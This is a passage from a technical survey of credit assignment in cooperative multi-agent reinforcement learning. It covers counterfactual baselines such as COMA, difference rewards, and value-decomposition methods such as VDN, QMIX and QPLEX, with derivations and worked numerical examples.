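| Estimated/estimated reward | 1 | $2n$ | 0 |
| One central model for both terms | 1 | 0 | $n+1$ |
| One small model per agent | 1 | 1 | $n$ |
| Exact CLEAN rewards | 1 | $2n$ | 0 |
| Learned CLEAN rewards | 1 | 1 | $2n$ |

Agents can run their evaluations and queries in parallel. If scoring an outcome means adding $n$ terms, $n$ evaluations take about $n^2$ operations, or 100 million per step for 10,000 agents. The total is much smaller when each agent affects only a few terms, as in the bar problem, where removing an agent changes the attendance on one night.

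The time that reruns take is a bigger obstacle. Proper and Tumer's simulator handled 26,000 flights per second, so one run of the 400-airport test would take about 0.55 seconds. Rerunning it for each of the 395 agents would take over three and a half minutes per episode, or 60 hours for 1,000 episodes. Generating 10,000 training examples at the same speed would take about an hour and a half, and each episode would then need only one run.

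The saving depends on how much data the model needs, which the table does not include. In the plus-or-minus-one game, a small model trained only on one agent's action and $G$ needs the same $4(n-1)$ episodes as a critic, while a central model trained on every agent's action can solve for all $n$ effects from about $n$ exact examples. Proper and Tumer's networks had an easier task, because each had to learn only the effects of the few meter fixes around one airport.

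## Subtracting a counterfactual baseline

A policy-gradient learner can keep $G$ as every agent's reward and subtract the counterfactual value as a baseline in the update. In the traffic example, a constant baseline of 2,000 removed the usual number of arrivals but not the effect of the 40 arrivals lost at other junctions. A baseline that depends on what the other junctions did can remove that effect too.

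### Why the expected gradient stays the same

Let $b(s,a_{-i})$ be any function of the state and the other agents' actions. Subtracting it from the reward, or from the action value, subtracts $b$ times the score from agent $i$'s gradient estimate. With $s$ and $a_{-i}$ fixed, $b$ is a constant, and the average of the subtracted term over agent $i$'s actions is

$$b\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=b\sum_{a_i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=b\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=b\,\nabla_{\theta_i}1=0.$$

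The first equality holds because the gradient of $\log\pi_i$ is the gradient of $\pi_i$ divided by $\pi_i$. The last holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters. Since the average is zero for every $s$ and $a_{-i}$, it is also zero when averaged over them. This remains true when the agents share parameters, because each agent's term averages to zero separately.

The proof requires that agent $i$'s action does not affect anything $b$ depends on. This condition holds when agents act simultaneously. It fails if $b$ uses the action of a teammate who watched agent $i$ move first, or a state that came after agent $i$ acted.

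In the plus-or-minus-one game, let $b$ be the sum of the other agents' choices. The estimate is then $(G-b)\,a_i=a_i^2=1$ in every episode, so its variance falls from $n-1$ to zero. But using this baseline requires knowing how the other agents' choices affect $G$.

### How COMA works

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed learning this from experience. Their algorithm, COMA, repeats these steps:

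1. The agents act, and the algorithm records the states, joint actions and rewards.
2. It trains a centralised critic $\hat Q(s,a)$ to predict the return. The training targets combine observed rewards with the critic's own estimates for later steps.
3. For each agent, it holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages $\hat Q$ over the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by the agent's current policy.
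4. It subtracts this average from the value of the actual joint action, which gives the agent's advantage:

$$\hat A_i(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i)\,\hat Q(s,a_i',a_{-i}).$$

5. It multiplies the agent's score by this advantage and updates the policy.

Suppose that, given what the other 99 agents did in the bad minute, the critic predicts 1,963 arrivals if agent 37 chooses east–west and 1,960 if it chooses north–south. If agent 37 was equally likely to choose either, the baseline is 1,961.5 and the advantage of east–west is 1.5. The update makes east–west more likely, even though $G$ was below average.

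A critic with a separate output for every joint action would need $2^{100}$ outputs for the traffic lights. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of agent $i$'s actions, so it needs only two here. One pass through the network therefore gives every value in the formula, and the same network works for all the agents.

The advantage is the aristocrat utility with $\hat Q$ in place of $G$. In a one-step task with an exact critic, the two are identical, so agent 3 in the site example would again get 3 for visiting B. Amato describes COMA as computing the difference from a learned critic rather than from a model of the environment.

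Foerster and colleagues point out that COMA avoids the aristocrat utility's self-consistency problem because each update uses the baseline for the current policy, and that baseline does not change the expected gradient.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles with teams of three to five units, each of which could see only as far as it could shoot. The most informative comparison was with a version that also learned $Q$ but subtracted the state value $V(s)$ instead of the counterfactual average. With five marines, COMA won 81% of battles and the other version won 71%. In the other three scenarios, COMA led by 4 to 8 percentage points. These teams were too small to test how the benefit changes with $n$. Foerster and colleagues found that exploration, rather than the centralised critic, limited scaling, though they expected critics to be harder to train with many agents.

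### A bound without the number of agents

Theorem 1 of Kuba and colleagues bounds the extra variance of the joint-value estimator by a sum over all the other agents. Their Theorem 2 compares COMA with the same own-value estimator, assuming exact critics:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat g_i^{\text{COMA}}\big]-\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat g_i^{\text{own}}\big]\le\frac{(\epsilon_iB)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Of the agents' largest local advantages, only agent $i$'s own, $\epsilon_i$, appears in this bound. The proof first drops the own-value estimator's variance, which can only increase the left-hand side because a variance cannot be negative. At each step, COMA's estimate is the local advantage times the score. This product has length at most $\epsilon_iB$, so its variance is at most $(\epsilon_iB)^2$. Adding up the discounted steps gives the result.

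That last step again treats the time steps as uncorrelated. To allow for correlation, we can replace $1-\gamma^2$ with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the bound, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. With $\gamma=0.99$ this makes the bound about 200 times as large, but it still does not contain $n$.

However, $\epsilon_i$ can itself grow with the team. In the simplified congestion game it is about $2n$, so for 1,500 agents Theorem 2 allows a variance of about 9 million. The actual variance with an exact counterfactual baseline is

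$$\frac{4(n-1)^3}{n^3},$$

which is below 4 for any number of agents. With only a constant baseline, it was 2,994 for 1,500 agents. The counterfactual baseline works so well here because an agent usually shares its resource with only a few others.

Like the aristocrat utility, a counterfactual baseline does not remove the noise that comes from interactions. In the game with 50 pairs, an agent needed about 5,000 episodes to learn which action suited its partner. An exact counterfactual baseline cancels the rewards of the other 49 pairs and reduces this to 96 episodes, the same as for a pair playing alone.

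### The baseline with the least variance

COMA weights each alternative action by its probability, but this does not minimize the variance. To find the best baseline, fix $s$ and $a_{-i}$, and let $q$ be the value of agent $i$'s action and $u$ the squared length of its score. The expected gradient does not depend on $b$, so the variance is lowest when $b$ minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-b)^2u\big]=b^2\,\mathbb{E}[u]-2b\,\mathbb{E}[qu]+\mathbb{E}[q^2u].$$

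This is a quadratic in $b$ with its minimum at

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[q\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[u]},$$

which is Theorem 3. The optimal baseline is also an average of the action values, but it gives extra weight to actions with long scores. In the usual softmax policy, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, these are the rare actions.

The full score can have around 10,000 components, so Kuba and colleagues calculate $u$ from the gradient with respect to the network's outputs instead. For a softmax policy, this gives $u=1+\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a')^2-2\pi_i(a_i)$.

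In their example, the teammates' actions are fixed and agent $i$ has three actions:

| Action | Probability | Value | Weight in the optimal baseline | Value minus COMA's baseline | Value minus optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.14 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.43 | 88.3 | 56.3 |

COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal baseline $b^*$ is about 43.7. The published variances are 1,321 with no baseline, 1,015 with COMA's and 673 with the optimal one. The COMA figure has a small arithmetic error and should be 1,020. By Theorem 4, the excess variance of any baseline $b$ is $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[u]$, which here is $(11.7-43.65)^2\times0.34\approx347$, and $673+347=1{,}020$.

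All of this variance comes from agent $i$'s own random choice of action, so the example doesn't show how noise grows with the team. The learner could remove the variance more simply by averaging the gradient over all three actions instead of sampling one, since the critic already supplies a value for each. The optimal baseline is still convenient for algorithms such as PPO that update from sampled actions.

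### Tests of the optimal baseline

Kuba and colleagues tested the optimal baseline in 2021, with five runs per task. COMA earned higher rewards with it on three easy StarCraft maps. On a harder map, where three agents faced five opponents, the baseline raised the win rate of multi-agent PPO from zero to 90%. They report that it reduced the variance of the gradient's length by 40% on a map with 27 agents.

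The results were weaker in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which each agent controlled part of a robot, such as a leg. Performance improved on most of the four robots, but the standard deviation of the gradient's length fell by only 3% to 9%, and no reduction exceeded twice its combined standard error. The gradient's length also changes as the policy improves, so its standard deviation measures estimation noise only indirectly.

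For the PPO tests, Kuba and colleagues replaced the usual state-value critic with an action-value critic. They also left out generalized advantage estimation, a standard way to reduce noise in returns, because it requires a state-value critic. Because they tested the optimal baseline against this modified PPO, their results don't show whether it would improve the usual version. Yang and Liu still used the state-value version as a comparison for their own method in 2026.

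An earlier result for single agents also gives reason for caution. George Tucker and colleagues reported in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that baselines that depend on actions had no advantage over those that depend only on the state, as Kuba and colleagues acknowledge. A single agent has no teammates' noise to subtract, so this does not rule out a benefit in teams. But teams could have a similar problem, because a baseline for the current joint action removes little of the noise in a return if most of it comes from later in the episode.

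### Learning the reward instead of the action value

A critic such as COMA's is hard to train because its targets change along with its own estimates for later steps, and the correct values change whenever any agent's policy does. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by learning the immediate reward instead. In the traffic example, the number of arrivals in the next minute depends only on the current traffic and lights, whereas the action value also depends on how all 100 agents behave afterwards.

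Their method trains a network $\hat G(s,a)$ to predict the observed reward, which is ordinary regression with fixed targets. At each step, it subtracts the predicted average over agent $i$'s possible actions from the actual reward. It then adds up these differences from step $t$ onward to get the difference return:

$$\Delta_{i,t}=\sum_{l\ge0}\gamma^l\Big[G_{t+l}-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s_{t+l})\,\hat G(s_{t+l},a_i',a_{-i,t+l})\Big].$$

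The return minus the counterfactual baseline replaces the ordinary return in the policy gradient. If the reward function is known, the learner can use it directly instead of estimating it with a network.

The reward can be much easier to learn than a critic, as a longer version of the plus-or-minus-one game shows. Suppose 100 agents play the game ten times per episode, choosing at random, and try to maximize the total without discounting. A linear model of the immediate reward has 100 unknown weights, and about 100 joint actions, or ten episodes, are enough to determine them. A linear critic for the first step, fitted to the total return, has the same weights to learn, but the nine later steps add noise with a variance of 900. By the two-standard-deviation test, determining the sign of one agent's weight then takes roughly 3,700 episodes. Using the critic's own later estimates as targets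 can reduce this noise, but it brings back the moving targets.

Castellini and colleagues report that their methods significantly outperformed other policy-gradient methods, particularly with more agents. Learning the reward can still be difficult, because the reward network has the same inputs as a centralised critic and has to cover the same joint actions.

Their convergence proof also has a gap. It treats the whole subtracted sum as a baseline, but that sum includes terms for later states, which agent $i$'s action can change. In the gate example, agent 1's action at the step when agent 2 collects the sample does not affect the reward, so the method subtracts the full 10. Agent 1 again gets no credit for opening the gate, which changes its expected gradient. With an accurate critic, COMA would give agent 1 credit for opening the gate, because $Q$ includes later rewards. The proof therefore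 holds for one-step tasks, and for longer tasks in which an agent's actions do not affect later states.

### Does the noise still grow with the team?

Yang and Liu write that cross-agent noise still grows with the number of agents in counterfactual methods, and they list COMA's variance as proportional to $n$. This seems to contradict Theorem 2. Much of the disagreement arises because Yang and Liu analyse estimates that multiply the score by a term based on sampled returns, while Theorem 2 assumes that the learner knows $Q$ exactly.

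The ten-step game separates the two cases. The table gives the variance of agent $i$'s gradient estimate for its first action:

| What multiplies the score | Variance with $n$ agents | With 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled return | $10n-1$ | 999 |
| Sampled return minus a counterfactual baseline for the first step | $9n$ | 900 |
| Difference return with an exact reward function | 9 | 9 |
| COMA's advantage with an exact critic | 0 | 0 |

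A baseline for the first step cancels what the other 99 agents did at that step but not what they do in the next nine, so it removes only a tenth of the variance, and the rest still grows with $n$. The difference return also subtracts the other agents' later contributions, leaving only the agent's own later choices. This is safe here because no action affects a later state. An exact critic averages over all agents' future actions, so it leaves no noise.

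COMA as published uses the critic's value for the actual action as well as for the alternatives, so it does not belong in the second row. When the critic is accurate, COMA therefore cancels the noise from the other agents' actions and leaves some of the noise from the agent's own. Yang and Liu's note that it reduces the noise from an agent's own actions but not from the others' is wrong in that case. In their congestion game, Yang and Liu measured the variance of the plain policy gradient, not of COMA.

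In practice, COMA has to learn its critic, which makes it depend on $n$ again. With a linear critic in the ten-step game, the other agents' weights cancel from the advantage, and the gradient estimate equals the critic's weight for agent $i$ in every episode. The estimate therefore has no visible noise, but its sign can be wrong. Finding the right sign from total returns takes roughly 3,700 episodes for 100 agents and 37,000 for 1,000.

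By Theorem 2, an accurate counterfactual baseline can stop gradient noise from growing with the number of agents, provided that $\epsilon_i$ does not grow. But learning from a shared return still gets harder as agents are added, as Yang and Liu point out. Using the sampled return with a learned baseline keeps the expected gradient correct but leaves the noise from later steps. Using the critic for both the return and the baseline removes that noise but can bias the gradient until the critic has seen enough data.

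## Splitting the team's value into one value per agent

COMA's critic is hard to learn for a large team because it can represent any effect of the joint action on the return. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler model, in which the team's value is the sum of one value function per agent. Each agent can choose the action that maximizes its own value function, so it doesn't need a separate policy.

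### One value function per agent

A value decomposition network (VDN) gives agent $i$ a network that takes the agent's observation $o_i$ and outputs a number $q_i(o_i,a_i)$ for each possible action. These numbers are the agent's part of the team's value, and the model's prediction of the return is their sum:

$$\hat Q(o,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(o_i,a_i).$$

Training is a form of Q-learning, with these steps:

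1. Each agent observes its situation and usually takes the action with the highest $q_i$, but sometimes explores.
2. The team receives $G$, and each agent makes its next observation $o_i'$.
3. The algorithm calculates a target for the prediction, $y=G+\gamma\sum_i\max_{a_i'}q_i(o_i',a_i')$. In a one-step task, the target is just $G$.
4. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared error $(y-\hat Q)^2$.

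Only the sum has a target, so the designer never has to decide how to divide $G$ among the agents.

Adding up the parts also makes the maximum in step 3 easy to find. The joint action with the highest total consists of each agent's own best action, so 100 traffic junctions with two settings each require checking 200 numbers instead of $2^{100}$ joint actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives this as a reason the method scales. After training, each agent keeps its own network and needs no information from the others. Researchers call the underlying property Individual-Global-Max (IGM), which means the agents' separate best choices together form the best joint action according to the model.

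### How one error teaches every part

Let $\delta=y-\hat Q$ be the prediction error. Agent $i$'s parameters change by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}q_i(o_i,a_i),$$

with the same $\delta$ for every agent. An independent Q-learner that receives $G$ would compare the target with its own estimate alone, so everything the other agents did would appear in its error.

In the bad minute of the traffic example, when $G$ was 1,963 instead of the usual 2,000, an independent learner at junction 37 would lower its estimate for east–west. Suppose instead that the other 99 parts already sum to 1,960 for the actions those agents took, and that agent 37's part is 0 for either setting. The error is then $1{,}963 - 1{,}960 = +3$, which is the true effect of choosing east–west.

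This error raises all 100 parts, since no one can tell from a single minute which agent caused the extra arrivals. But the other junctions will take the same actions again in minutes when agent 37 chooses north–south. Their parts will then predict too many arrivals, and a negative error will lower them. Agent 37's part for east–west stays higher because the extra arrivals occur whenever the agent makes that choice.

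### Fitting all the parts at once

In the plus-or-minus-one game, we can give each agent one unknown weight $w_i$ and set $q_i(a_i)=w_ia_i$. Every weight should be 1. Learning them is then an ordinary regression with $n$ unknowns, in which each episode supplies one equation:

$$w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\dots+w_na_n=G.$$

An agent that averages $G\,a_i$ treats the other $n-1$ terms as noise. The regression includes those terms, so it can account for the variation they cause. Bagnell and Ng's least-squares learner fitted the same kind of model, and fitting it requires about $n$ random joint actions when the rewards are exact.

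A VDN takes small gradient steps instead of solving the equations directly. If the weights start at zero and each one moves by $\delta a_i/n$ after every episode, their average squared error is multiplied by $1-1/n$ per episode. By the two-standard-deviation test, the sign of a weight is clear after about $1.6n$ episodes.

| Learner in the plus-or-minus-one game | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
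| Each agent averages $G\,a_i$ | 396 | 39,996 |
| Additive model, one gradient step per episode | 161 | 16,094 |
| Additive model, solving the equations | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Additive model with one shared weight | 1, unless the choices tie | 1, unless the choices tie |

The difference grows with training because the additive model's prediction errors shrink as its weights improve, while the averaging agent's data always contains noise from its teammates. After 1,000 episodes with 100 agents, averaging $G\,a_i$ gives an estimate with a variance of about 0.1, while the additive model's average squared error is about 0.00004.

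The lower bound on the number of trials needed to learn from a global reward still applies to a VDN, unless the agents share parameters or the designer knows something else about the task's structure. If the agents share a single weight, there is only one unknown, and any episode with nonzero $G$ determines it.

Joint fitting also can't remove randomness that the agents' actions don't explain. If each of the 100 agents' contributions includes random noise with a variance of 1, the averaging agent needs about 796 episodes and the regression about 500. The regression's advantage then falls from a factor of four to 1.6.

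### The lazy agent problem

Sunehag and colleagues designed the method partly to deal with what they call the lazy agent problem. One agent learns something useful first. The second agent's exploration then gets in the first agent's way and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do little or nothing.

The additive model can help when the first agent's results vary for reasons visible in its own observations. Suppose it usually earns the team 10 but is badly placed in one episode and earns only 5, while the second agent brings back its first item, worth 3, for a total of 8. If the second agent compared this total with the usual 10, fetching the item would look like a mistake. But if the first agent's part of the sum correctly predicts 5, the error is $+3$ and fetching looks worthwhile.

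In the original experiments, Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition with two agents in small grid worlds where each agent saw only part of the map. It generally performed better than independent learners or a single learner that controlled both agents, especially when the agents shared network weights or had information about their roles.

Decomposition alone did not always prevent laziness. In a version of the game Fetch where agents collected items through a single corridor, one agent still became lazy when the agents had separate networks. Sharing weights fixed this. Decomposition alone probably failed because agents block each other in a narrow corridor, and a sum of per-agent values cannot represent how the value of entering depends on whether another agent is already inside. With shared weights, the second agent can use what the first has learned about fetching, even if its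 own early attempts failed.

### A game that a sum cannot fit

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, use a small game to show what an additive model gets wrong. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and their shared reward is

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&-12&-12\\-12&0&0\\-12&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are agent 1's actions and the columns are agent 2's. The team gets its highest reward, 8, when both agents choose their first action, but it gets −12 when only one of them does.

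If the data contain all nine joint actions equally often, the best additive prediction for a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The first row and column each average $-5.33$, the others average $-4$, and the overall average is $-4.44$. The prediction for the best cell is therefore

$$-5.33-5.33+4.44=-6.22,$$

and the prediction for each zero cell is $-4-4+4.44=-3.56$. Each agent prefers its second or third action, so the team settles for 0.

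| Joint action | True reward | Additive fit | QMIX after training | QPLEX after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first action | 8 | −6.2 | −8 | 8 |
| Only one chooses the first action | −12 | −4.9 | −8 | −12 |
| Neither chooses the first action | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | 0 |

In Son and colleagues' experiment, VDN's values differed somewhat from the exact fit after 20,000 steps of random play, but the agents still preferred the cells with zero reward. QMIX and QPLEX, described below, are more flexible methods.

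As in Lyu and colleagues' game, the agents avoid the best joint action because a partner that chooses at random rarely picks its part of that action. If each agent instead chooses its first action with probability $p$, that action earns $20p-12$ on average, compared with $-12p$ for either alternative. The additive model therefore ranks the first action highest when $p$ is above $3/8$ (37.5%), slightly more than the 33.3% of uniform play.

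This explains why agents can choose well even when their model's values are inaccurate. Garrido-Merchán considers a two-action version of the game with rewards of 8, $-12$, $-12$ and 0, and notes that the best additive approximation is wrong by 8 in every cell, however much data the learner has. With two actions, uniform play means $p=1/2$, and the fitted values are 0 for the cell with reward 8, $-4$ for the two cells with reward $-12$, and $-8$ for the cell with reward 0. The cell with the highest reward therefore still has the highest fitted value, so both agents choose correctly.

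It also means that the agents' own behaviour affects whether they stay at the best joint action. Suppose that in the three-action game each agent chooses at random in 10% of episodes and otherwise takes its preferred action. If both currently prefer the first action, each chooses it 93% of the time and the additive model predicts 7.9 for the best joint action, so they keep choosing it. If both prefer another action, each chooses the first one only 3% of the time, and they keep making the worse choice.

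In tasks with many steps, inaccurate values can cause a more serious problem, because the model's predictions become part of its own targets. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task with two agents and two states in which the additive model's values grow without limit when the data come from random play. It also proves that if the agents explore little enough and otherwise follow their current preferences, at least one stable set of values leads to the best policy. This does not guarantee that training will reach those values from any given starting point.

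A VDN can therefore learn poorly from old data. When Wang and colleagues trained one on fixed records of StarCraft II battles, it performed poorly, even though the records were collected while training another VDN. QTRAN and QPLEX, which are more flexible methods, performed much better when trained on the same records.

### Richer ways to combine the parts

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network that can combine the parts in a nonlinear way. As Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the combination only has to be monotonic, so that raising any agent's part never lowers the total:

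$$\hat Q=f_s(q_1,\dots,q_n),\qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial q_i}\ge0.$$

Each agent can then still maximize its own part without lowering the team's predicted value. QMIX enforces this condition by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. A second network generates those weights from the global state, so how much an agent's part matters can change with the situation. Both networks are needed only during training.

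Monotonic mixing helps with tasks like the one where a site adds 10 to $G$ only if two agents visit. For a team of two with uniform data, an additive model predicts 7.5 when both visit, 2.5 when one does and $-2.5$ when neither does. QMIX can fit the true values of 10, 0 and 0 exactly. If each agent's value is 1 when it visits and 0 when it stays away, the mixing network can output 0 when the values add up to 0 or 1, and 10 when they add up to 2.

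A monotonic combination cannot fit the three-action game exactly, because it has to rank an agent's actions the same way whatever the partner does. In this game, an agent should choose its first action if its partner does and avoid it otherwise. In training, QMIX predicted about $-8$ for each of the five cells where at least one agent takes its first action, which is the average payoff of those cells, and 0 for the rest.

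The monotonic constraint alone does not force the wrong choice, although Son and colleagues attribute this result to it. A monotonic function that predicts 8 for the best cell and $-6$ for every other cell would lead both agents to the best action, and its squared errors add up to 288, compared with 320 for the function QMIX learned. Training therefore seems to have stopped at a local optimum, perhaps because the first action looks bad on average early on. Weighted QMIX, a later variant, gives more weight to promising joint actions when fitting the model, and it solves a harder version of this game.

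QPLEX can represent any value function that satisfies IGM. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, first split each agent's part into its highest value $v_i$ and an advantage $A_i=q_i-v_i$, which is zero for the agent's best action and negative otherwise. Leaving out some rescaling of the parts, the team's value is

$$\hat Q=\sum_i v_i+\sum_i\lambda_i(s,a)\,A_i,\qquad\lambda_i>0.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on the whole joint action. Since they are always positive, the total is highest when every advantage is zero, so each agent can still choose its own action.

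In the three-action game, suppose the $v_i$ add up to 8 and each agent's advantage is 0 for its first action and $-1$ for the other two. If only agent 2 chooses another action, $\lambda_2=20$ gives $8-20=-12$. If both do, $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=4$ gives $8-4-4=0$. This matches all nine rewards, and the trained network learned almost exactly these totals.

This flexibility means there is much more to learn. With ten agents and three actions each, an additive model of one situation has 21 free numbers, while an unrestricted table of joint actions has 59,049. QPLEX does not store such a table, but its network has to generalize well from a small fraction of the joint actions. In a harder version of the three-action game, larger networks for the weights learned faster. For StarCraft, Wang and colleagues used a small one because complex networks were harder to train efficiently. *Beyond Monotonicity*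 (2025) likewise credits QPLEX with strong results but describes its more complex architecture as a drawback.

QTRAN instead learns an unrestricted joint value alongside an additive one, and uses penalties to make the two agree on the best action. This worked in the three-action game, but in the QPLEX paper's StarCraft tests, the penalties no longer reliably kept the two values in agreement, and QTRAN had the worst overall results.

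### Larger teams

Researchers developed most of these methods on small teams. The original VDN experiments had two agents, and Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams to future work. Rashid and colleagues argue that a fully centralised critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. They found that QMIX beat VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning on their StarCraft benchmark, particularly in harder battles and in teams with different kinds of units.

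The QPLEX tests covered 17 StarCraft battles with 2 to 27 agents. QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over the battles, was at least 10 percentage points higher than any other tested method's. It was the best method in up to eight battles and fell behind in two. These results show that QPLEX can train a team of 27, but not how much more data it needs as $n$ grows, because the battles also differ in units, opponents and terrain.

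Son and colleagues compared team sizes more directly. Predators earned 1 when at least two caught a prey together and lost between 0.5 and 1.5 when one caught it alone. Predators trained with VDN or QMIX learned only limited cooperation in teams of two with the larger penalties, and learned to run away from the prey in teams of four. The larger team also had two prey instead of one, so team size was not the only change. QTRAN's basic version failed to earn a positive reward with four predators and the largest penalty, although a variant with stricter training conditions kept improving.

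Overestimation is another reason to expect trouble in large teams. The target in step 3 uses each agent's highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose each agent has two equally good actions, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher estimate is then too high by 0.056 on average. For 100 agents, the sum is too high by 5.6 on average, while the total error for any fixed joint action has a standard deviation of only 1, because the individual errors mostly cancel. The bias in an additive target therefore grows linearly with $n$, while the random error grows as $\sqrt n$.

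*QSIM* (2026) addresses this bias by accounting for how similar actions are when it calculates the target. Adding it to VDN, QMIX and QPLEX matched or improved their results in every environment tested. This suggests that overestimation was still limiting all three methods, but it does not show how the bias changes with team size. All three are still standard baselines, for example in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

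### Reading the parts as contributions

The value $q_i$ does not generally measure agent $i$'s contribution to the team, because many different sets of parts give the same total. For example, adding 100 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 100 from all of agent 2's changes neither the team's predicted value nor any agent's choice, so a higher part does not show that an agent contributed more. In the plus-or-minus-one game, $q_i$ can be read as agent $i$'s contribution because each agent's true effect is a separate term of $G$.

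The differences between an agent's own actions are more meaningful. For one-step tasks in which all agents observe the same state and explore independently, Wang and colleagues proved that the best additive fit is

$$q_i(a_i)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid a_i]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[G]+c_i,\qquad\sum_i c_i=0.$$

The averages are over the other agents' actions in the data, and the $c_i$ are the arbitrary offsets. Wang and colleagues interpret this as implicit counterfactual credit, because it compares the result of the agent's action with the usual result. Unlike a difference reward, it measures the action's average effect rather than its effect given what the other agents actually did.

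In the example with three agents and two sites, site A was worth 10 and site B was worth 6. If the agents choose at random during training, choosing A gives an average $G$ of 14.5 and choosing B gives 13.5. With no offsets, each agent's part is 5.2 for A and 4.2 for B. When agents 1 and 2 go to A and agent 3 goes to B, agent 3 has the lowest part, although its difference reward is 6 and the others' are 0. If each agent chose the site with the higher part, all three would go to A and the team would earn 10 instead of the 16 it would earn by visiting both sites.

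The data may also be insufficient to separate two agents' contributions. If two neighbouring junctions always change their lights together and this adds 5 arrivals, the model can assign all 5 to either junction or split them in any way. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the credit in a VDN as depending on how well an agent's observation and action predict the team's return. An agent that only observes that a delivery is about to happen can therefore receive some of the credit for it.

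In the original experiments, the values learned for each agent followed the events in which that agent earned a reward. Each agent saw only the area around it, so its own observations were usually the best predictor of its own successes. The values would be much harder to interpret in a team whose members all see the same things.

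## Using local interaction and models of the system

A value decomposition network has to learn how each agent affects $G$ from $G$ alone, but a designer often knows something about this already. A traffic engineer knows which junctions feed which, and a queueing model can show how a well-run data centre would spread its load. Several methods use such knowledge to reduce cross-agent noise.

### Counting only the rewards an agent can affect

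Le and Ta assume that $G$ is the sum of local rewards $r_j$, that the learner observes every $r_j$, and that each $r_j$ depends only on agent $j$'s own state and action. A dependence graph shows which agents can affect agent $j$'s next state, so an agent's effect on others spreads through the team one link per step.

Suppose a green light at junction 37 affects traffic at junction 38 after one minute and at junction 39 after two. Agent 37 should then count junction 38's rewards only from one minute after the light and junction 39's only from two minutes after, because the light cannot have affected earlier rewards at those junctions.

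Le and Ta call this delay the meeting time. Let $T_{ij}$ be the number of steps before agent $i$'s action at step $t$ can affect agent $j$'s reward. It is 0 for the agent's own reward and infinite if the action never reaches agent $j$. The gradient estimate from one episode is

$$\hat g_i=\sum_t\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k\ge t+T_{ij}}\gamma^k r_{j,k}.$$

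Leaving out rewards that an agent's action cannot affect doesn't change the expected gradient, just as subtracting a baseline doesn't. If no agents are linked, each learns from its local reward alone. If all are linked, the estimate leaves out only the other agents' rewards at the current step.

Le and Ta's bound on the number of samples uses the graph to replace a factor of $n^2$ with the sum of the expected values of $\gamma^{T_{ij}}$ over all pairs of agents. This reduces the bound by a factor of $n$ for unconnected agents but does not reduce it for a fully connected team. Their proof incorrectly bounds the squared length of a sum of gradients by the sum of their squared lengths. If $n$ agents each earn a constant reward of 1, the true value is $n$ times that bound. Correcting this error increases the reduction for unconnected agents to a factor of $n^2$, but there is still no reduction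 for a fully connected team.

Many real systems fall in between, because each agent directly affects only a few others but eventually affects everyone. In a ring of 100 agents that each influence their two neighbours, the sum of $\gamma^{T_{ij}}$ for one agent is about 19 when $\gamma=0.9$ and about 79 when $\gamma=0.99$, compared with 100 without the graph. The graph therefore helps much less when future rewards are discounted only slightly.

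### Learning the graph, and getting it wrong

An unnecessary link in the graph adds noise by keeping some irrelevant rewards. A missing link is worse because it discards a real effect, and more data won't correct that. Without the link from junction 37 to junction 38, agent 37 could again learn to release cars into a full road.

Le and Ta bound the resulting error in terms of $\varepsilon$, which measures how far the true next-state probabilities are from those of some system that fits the assumed graph. The bound is loose for long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, it exceeds the largest possible error unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.003.

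If the graph is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it by inferring actions from their outcomes. One network predicts agent $i$'s action from agent $i$'s state. A second network also takes agent $j$'s state before and after the action as input. If this extra information reduces the uncertainty about the action by more than 10%, the algorithm adds a link from $i$ to $j$. Because the estimated graph is unreliable, the algorithm gives a small weight to rewards that an agent seems unable to affect, instead of dropping them.

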